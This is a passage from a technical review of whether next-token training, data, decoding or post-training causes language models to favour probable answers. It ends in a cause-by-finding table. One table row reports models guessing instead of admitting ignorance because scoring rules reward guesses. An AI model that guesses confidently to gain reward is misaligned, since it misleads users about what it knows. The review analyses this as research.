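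Iyer and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 sentences each, then fine-tuned them on seven benchmarks. They report that concept training was consistently better than next-token training, but their detailed results are mixed. After training on all three text sources together, the best concept version scored 85.5% on a test of logical inference, compared with 87.2% for a next-token version. After training on news alone, the best concept version scored 65.1% at detecting fake news, compared with 69.5% for a next-token version. They tried 32 concept versions and only eight next-token versions, so the best concept version had more chances to score well by luck. The version that best predicted unseen text was trained with the ordinary next-token loss on sentences with swapped nouns.

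*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for describing every word that could plausibly come next. If the text says that Mary works in a hospital and continues "Mary is a", a model may favour "nurse", although "doctor" would fit too. The model writes a description of the possible next words, and a second model, which is given only that description, predicts the next word. The reward is the probability that the second model gives to the actual next word. A small penalty discourages descriptions that settle on one word too soon.

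Shen and colleagues compared their new method with other objectives at the same positions in the text, about 45,000 in all. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 69.7% on ten reasoning benchmarks before this training, 62.6% after a form of next-token training and 70.8% after the new method. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 67.1%, 36.4% and 67.4%. The large drops are probably weak evidence of a preference for probable words because, as they note, further training on raw text can damage a tuned model's ability to follow instructions. Their finding about ambiguous words is more relevant. When asked to define words with several meanings, the models trained with the new method were the least likely to give only one.

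### Would a diffusion model write "own"?

None of these comparisons varied how probable the right answer was as text. They show that the objective affects which facts a model can retrieve and whether it learns to plan, but not that next-token training causes the preference for probable answers.

Changing to diffusion may not remove this preference. A masked diffusion model also minimises a form of log loss on ordinary text, so it learns which words are common. If it decodes a cipher imperfectly, then by the Bayesian argument it should also lean toward "own". Like that argument, Kalai and colleagues' proof about false statements doesn't depend on the order in which a model predicts words.

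A direct test would be to train a next-token model and a diffusion model on the same text, then give both the matched sets of cipher sentences. The two models would need similar overall accuracy, because a model that decodes less reliably should rely more on its prior whatever its objective. If both favoured probable sentences equally, the training text would explain the bias better than next-token prediction does. McCoy and colleagues leave the effects of other objectives to future work.

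### People and believable conclusions

People also let their expectations influence tasks where those expectations should make no difference. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and five language models the same logic problems. Some problems had believable content, some contradicted common knowledge, and some used nonsense words.

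People and models were most clearly similar on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, one might argue that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. This argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students, but its conclusion sounds right. People and models both tended to call such arguments valid. When the conclusion was hard to believe, their answers depended more on the logic. The same individual problems also tended to be difficult for both, even after the researchers accounted for problem type.

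On simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, whether the conclusion was believable had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of either people or models. In the Wason task, one chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. If the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7, the right choice is D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than 3 can break the rule. People and most of the models did better when the rule described a realistic situation. But the large models generally did better than people overall, and they made different mistakes.

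A preference for expected answers is therefore not unique to text predictors. The models may have learned it from text by people who reason this way, which would make it an effect of the data. Or it may arise in any system that combines uncertain reasoning with prior knowledge. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also varied how believable a conclusion was, which is different from how probable its wording is.

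Language models may still be more sensitive than people to how common a task or an answer is. A person who can decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places can presumably also decode one that shifts them by 12, if more slowly. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive because they can hold a rule in mind and apply it step by step. They did not give people the same tests, so this remains a guess.

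### Which cause fits which finding?

In the table, "firm" means changing the named cause changed the result, or the result follows from that cause by calculation. "Moderate" means the evidence favours the named cause but does not rule out another, and "weak" means the link is mostly conjecture.

| Finding | Most likely cause | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy when the right answer is probable text | Data, with any objective that models text | Moderate | Experimenters varied the answers but not the objective; the case against next-token prediction in particular is weak |
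| A slight preference becomes the same answer every time | Decoding | Firm | Greedy decoding always takes the top token |
| Higher accuracy on common versions of a task | Data | Moderate | Paired tasks differ mainly in frequency, but nobody changed the training text |
| Recommending a walk to the car wash | Data | Weak | Researchers measured the preference for walking but not its source |
| Empty translations and repetitive loops | Decoding, acting on errors in the model's probabilities | Firm for decoding, weak for the source of the errors | The fault appears or disappears with the search method |
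| False statements about rarely mentioned facts | Data | Moderate | The proof covers any close fit to the distribution of text, and experiments agree with it only roughly |
| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | Post-training | Moderate | Common scoring rules reward guesses, but their effect on developers is untested |
| Filling gaps when the question lacks information | Post-training | Moderate | Abstention fell during tuning, but base models may already have filled many gaps |
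| Failure to plan on star graphs | Objective and data | Firm for small models | Changing either one made the task learnable |
| Earlier mistakes lead to new ones | Objective | Weak | Inserted errors lowered accuracy, but nobody compared objectives |
| The reversal curse | Objective, data and network | Firm | A change to the objective or the data reduced it, and the network determined how far a new objective helped |
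| A narrower choice of words | Post-training | Firm | Tuned models varied much less than their own base versions |
| Accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions | Data, or uncertain reasoning in general | Weak | People do the same |
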